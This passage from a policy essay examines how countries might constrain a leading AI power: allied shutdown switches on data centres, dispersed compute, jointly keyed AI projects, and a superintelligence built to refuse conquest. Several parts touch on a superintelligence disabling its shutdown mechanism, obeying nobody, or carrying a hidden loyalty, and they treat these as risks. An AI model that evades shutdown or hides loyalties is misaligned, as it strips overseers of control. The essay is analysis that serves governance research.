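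The equivalent for AI might be a limit on each country's chips, or a joint body that supervised the largest data centres. Chadefaux identifies several obstacles to bargains over power, and most of them apply to AI. Unlike warships, which do little besides fight, data centres can be used to design medicines as well as weapons, so a leading country that limited its military power would also have to give up growth. It would also become weaker relative to every other country. If the United States slowed down to reassure Europe, it would help China unless China slowed down too.

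Some sources of power are also hard to give up in small amounts. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, and the first superintelligence might change the balance of power just as suddenly. Leaders also face opposition at home. When the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, many in the army and on the right considered it treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who gets an agreement approved cannot stop a successor from abandoning it.

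Small states have particular reason to be wary of this remedy. In 1769, Russia won territory from Turkey so quickly that Austria considered intervening. The great powers restored the balance by dividing up parts of Poland, and Austria got a share. The United States and China could similarly calm each other's fears by sharing out other countries' minerals, data centres or markets.

### Holding a leader to its word

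Another approach leaves the leader strong but tries to ensure that it would be worse off if it broke its promise, or unable to break it. The table compares six ways to do this. Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, includes most of them, but most of the table's assessments are inferences.

| Device | What others must verify | Who could undo it | What it costs the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
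| Shutdown mechanisms held by allies | That they work, and that no important data centre lacks one | The leader's engineers or AI systems | Foreigners, or hackers, could stop much of its economy |
| Assets within reach of attack | How much of the leader's computing power is exposed | The leader, by defending or replacing the assets | Enemies can attack them too |
| Shares in AI companies | Who owns the shares and where the profits go | The leader's government | Part of the profits |
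| Dispersed compute | Where the chips are and who controls them | The leader, by building more at home | More sites to protect, and perhaps slower development |
| Shared control of an AI project | That no member has a secret project or hidden control of the systems | Whichever member has the data centres on its territory | It cannot use the systems alone |
| Superintelligence that refuses to subjugate others | That nobody could retrain, replace or defeat it | Nobody, if it is truly binding | Lasting control over its own army and politics |

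Davidson's shutdown mechanisms would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects governments to consider it only once they understand how much is at stake. He does not explain how allies would check that the mechanisms worked.

In the example, the follower needs 380 over the last nine years to make peace worthwhile, but the leader could get away with paying 90. The leader therefore gains 290 by breaking the deal, so the deal holds only if the leader expects to lose more than that by breaking it. Suppose the leader would lose data centres worth 1,000 if the enforcement mechanism worked. That would be more than enough if the mechanism were certain to work. But if the leader has a four in five chance of disabling it first, the expected loss is only 200, and the leader breaks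 the deal. People would have to design the mechanism before superintelligence exists, and it would have to withstand a superintelligence trying to get round it.

The allies would also have to be willing to use the mechanism against a country that could retaliate. Their threat would be more believable if the mechanism could shut down one data centre at a time, for the same reason Schelling recommended dividing large threats into small ones. Such a mechanism might also help people stop a superintelligence that obeyed nobody, provided the superintelligence had not disabled it.

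A weaker country needs no special mechanism to enforce an agreement if it can attack the leader's assets. Davidson suggests putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Other countries could probably count large satellites more easily than check a switch inside a foreign building. But the leader could build more data centres on the ground, and China could attack the satellites as easily as an ally could. This resembles deterrence by mutual sabotage, except that the leader makes itself vulnerable on purpose.

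Shares are the easiest device to arrange, because the companies get money to invest and a buyer can check its holding. In the example, a follower that owned 43 percent of the prize from next year would have enough income to prefer peace. But the shares would keep their value only if the leader respected foreign ownership. Pension funds in the leading country would object if their own shares lost value, but the June order showed that a government can single out foreigners at short notice.

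*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. It argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. But the dispersal has to continue as computing power grows. Suppose allies host 40 units of computing power and the leader has 60 at home. If the leader doubles its own stock every year while the allies add nothing, their share falls from 40 percent to less than 8 percent in three years. The allies would need an agreement that guarantees them a share of all future computing power, and copies of the best models to run on it.

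Shared control goes further by requiring several governments to consent before anyone changes or uses the systems. A joint project could split the necessary passwords or keys among its members, so none could act alone. Members would still need to know that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty, which AI inspectors might help them check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could study both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. Inspectors could similarly read a project's code and report only violations, but every member would first have to trust the inspectors.

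Joint projects are still vulnerable to whichever member hosts the data centres. If they were all in Texas, the United States could seize them and try to bypass the other members' keys. Placing them in several countries, so that no member had enough compute to continue alone, would make seizure much less useful. Shared control and dispersed compute therefore work better together than either does alone, as long as the members can detect a secret national project.

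### A superintelligence that refuses to conquer

Davidson's second stage is a backup in case middle powers lose their economic and military leverage. They would first ask for a pause in AI development. He thinks the United States might refuse if the danger of losing control of AI seemed low, and a pause would only postpone the problem. He therefore argues that they should also demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to help anyone subjugate other countries.

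The hopeful argument is that the United States would give up little under such an agreement. It could still become far richer than everyone else and protect itself, and would lose only the ability to conquer, which Davidson does not think it cares much about. In return, other countries would trade with it and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their citizens might be free and very rich in absolute terms, even if their economies became tiny compared with the American one. In a more ambitious version, the superintelligence would also guarantee them equal access to the best AI.

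Davidson himself objects that a promise built into an AI system binds the United States only if the country cannot get round it by retraining the system, switching it off, training a stronger one, changing the law or sending the army to destroy the data centres. A binding promise would therefore permanently hand military and political power to AI, and Davidson thinks Americans might consider that insane.

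Verification would also be extremely difficult. Foreign inspectors could perhaps check how developers trained the system, but they would also have to judge whether it could hold out against the American government and every other AI that government might use. Davidson compares that judgment to predicting who would win a civil war.

Unlike nearly every other device discussed here, this one relies on an AI system that, in one respect, obeys nobody. If its designers defined subjugation badly, nobody could correct the mistake. For example, the system might treat a peaceful embargo as an attack, or fail to recognise that a country had lost its independence through debt. The guarantee would also conflict with the allies' shutdown mechanisms, since anyone who could destroy the data centres could end it. The allies might accept that risk if they alone controlled the mechanisms, but the leader could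 then try to seize them.

Davidson thinks that, realistically, people would hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. In the meantime, he wants middle powers to demand that the United States publish the rules its government AI systems follow, and that military AI comply with international law. These steps are reversible, so they would not bind a determined government, but they could delay it and warn others. A rule that took a year to change would give other countries a year to respond, which is useful if they still have some means of doing so.

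### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Coalitions have commitment problems too, and Davidson discusses one in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy and growth favoured the larger bloc, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could exclude the other 25, and 14 of those 26 could exclude the other 12. The splitting could continue until only two people were left. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

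How much this fear would restrain people depends on their attitude to risk. If the economy's size stays fixed, each of the original 51 has an expected share of about 2 percent instead of 1 percent, however many times the group splits later. But if the later majorities form at random, each has only about a 4 percent chance of being among the last two. People who care mainly about their expected share would therefore take the first step, while those who prefer a secure 1 percent would hold back, as most governments probably would.

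Even cautious people can stop the first step only by acting together. If one person refuses to join, somebody else can take their place, and the person who refused falls behind with the other 49. The rest lack a majority only if at least 50 refuse. Fear of later splits would therefore restrain the first step most when the parties are roughly equal, none can predict who will be in the next majority, and enough of them can agree to refuse.

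Real coalitions are less equal. In Davidson's coalition of the United States and five partners, the United States produces almost half of the output. It could form a new majority with any one partner, while the partners could exclude it only if all five stayed together. Australia, the smallest partner, has good reason to worry about a second split. The United States has little reason to worry, and its consent matters most for the first step.

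Davidson gives several reasons why the fear might not stop a coalition. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that gives them a reason to exclude dictatorships but not one another. AI might let them commit never to split again, although they would need one of the devices described above, which have weaknesses. If the majority is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the arguments about ideology and government most convincing. Ideology offers less protection over decades, since a democratic member might become authoritarian.

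### The first AGI project as a world government

A successful joint project might end up governing more than AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would decide what the AGI should do when its written rules were unclear, and when to change those rules. If an intelligence explosion gave the project a decisive strategic advantage before others could stop it, those leaders would decide what happened to the world.

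A private company is least likely to reach this position, because its own government can watch it and take control. Other countries could still threaten to go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless a government project shared its models. A group of governments whose countries contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure.

Forethought draws several tentative conclusions about how to design such a project:

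- Several democratic governments should run it, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- Their agreement should be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat.
- Each member should have a fixed number of votes, with more votes for larger countries. Otherwise, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
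- Countries outside the project should get large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

Without such assurances, outsiders would have more reason to steal the models, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack. Forethought claims only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that this design is best overall. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

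Weighted votes could leave small members as powerless as Luxembourg was in the early Common Market. With 51 of 100 votes, the United States could decide everything alone by simple majority. But if decisions needed 75 votes, any group of members with 26 could block them. A small state should therefore pay more attention to the voting threshold than to how many votes it gets.

The temporary agreement also creates a new commitment problem. By the renegotiation date, the member with the most data centres might be much stronger than when it signed. If the agreement lapsed when talks failed, that member could refuse to compromise and keep what it had. Weaker members would do better if the old terms continued until everyone agreed on new ones. Countries outside the project would be in a worse position, since their sovereignty would depend on a promise from an organisation that no longer needed them.

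### Whether a divided world is worth securing

These devices are worthwhile only if a world with several centres of power would be better than one with a single centre. Davidson lists several reasons to think so, besides the danger of depending on one country's political system. Independent countries could try different ways of governing after AGI and copy the ones that worked. Middle powers would have reasons to support markets and democracy in the United States, because they would want competing American companies to sell them cheap AI and would expect a democratic United States to be a better ally. He also thinks that when many parties bargain over something like resources in space, they tend to appeal to principles that others can accept.

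But Davidson also sees risks of war, racing and dangerous technology in stronger middle powers. Competition can reward the country that takes the fewest precautions, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that more careful countries may then lower their own standards to keep up. Davidson adds that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its development.

Some people argue that concentrated control might be safer. If many groups had AI that could invent new weapons, preventing attacks might require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes, which would concentrate power anyway. They also argue that past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted their subjects' wealth or received bad advice, whereas a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, well informed and so rich that generosity would cost almost nothing. Since most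 people care at least a little about others, such a ruler might treat everyone well and even become wiser over time. Even people who find this plausible acknowledge a risk, perhaps between 1 and 10 percent, that the ruler would be horrible.

The argument depends on how people would think and act in a situation no one has ever been in. It also assumes an average person, but a struggle for absolute power may favour ruthless people. Rulers who could easily help others don't always do so, either. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had enough oil money to save many children's lives and did not, though unlike an absolute ruler, they still had to worry about losing power. If an absolute ruler turned out badly, nobody could remove them.

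Forethought replies that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100 million-fold, while extending the coalition to the whole world increases it only about another 80-fold. This count doesn't measure how well any of them would govern, but it suggests that a group of democracies could avoid much of the danger of one-person rule without giving every country its own superintelligence.

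The number of rulers matters less than whether each of them can act alone. Suppose each ruler has a 5 percent chance of being willing to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. With one absolute ruler, the risk is 5 percent. If five rulers share control and three must agree before anyone can act, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. If each of the five has a separate superintelligence and can cause the catastrophe alone, the risk is about 23 percent.

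Dividing power is safest when dangerous actions need several parties' consent, and a small state may gain more from a say in those decisions than from a superintelligence of its own. The benefit would be smaller if the parties had similar views or relied on the same AI advisers, since they might then make the same mistakes. A party that can block harmful actions can also block urgent ones, such as measures to stop an epidemic. If superintelligent systems obeyed nobody, a vote among governments would not restrain them, and having several separate projects would give people more chances to lose control.
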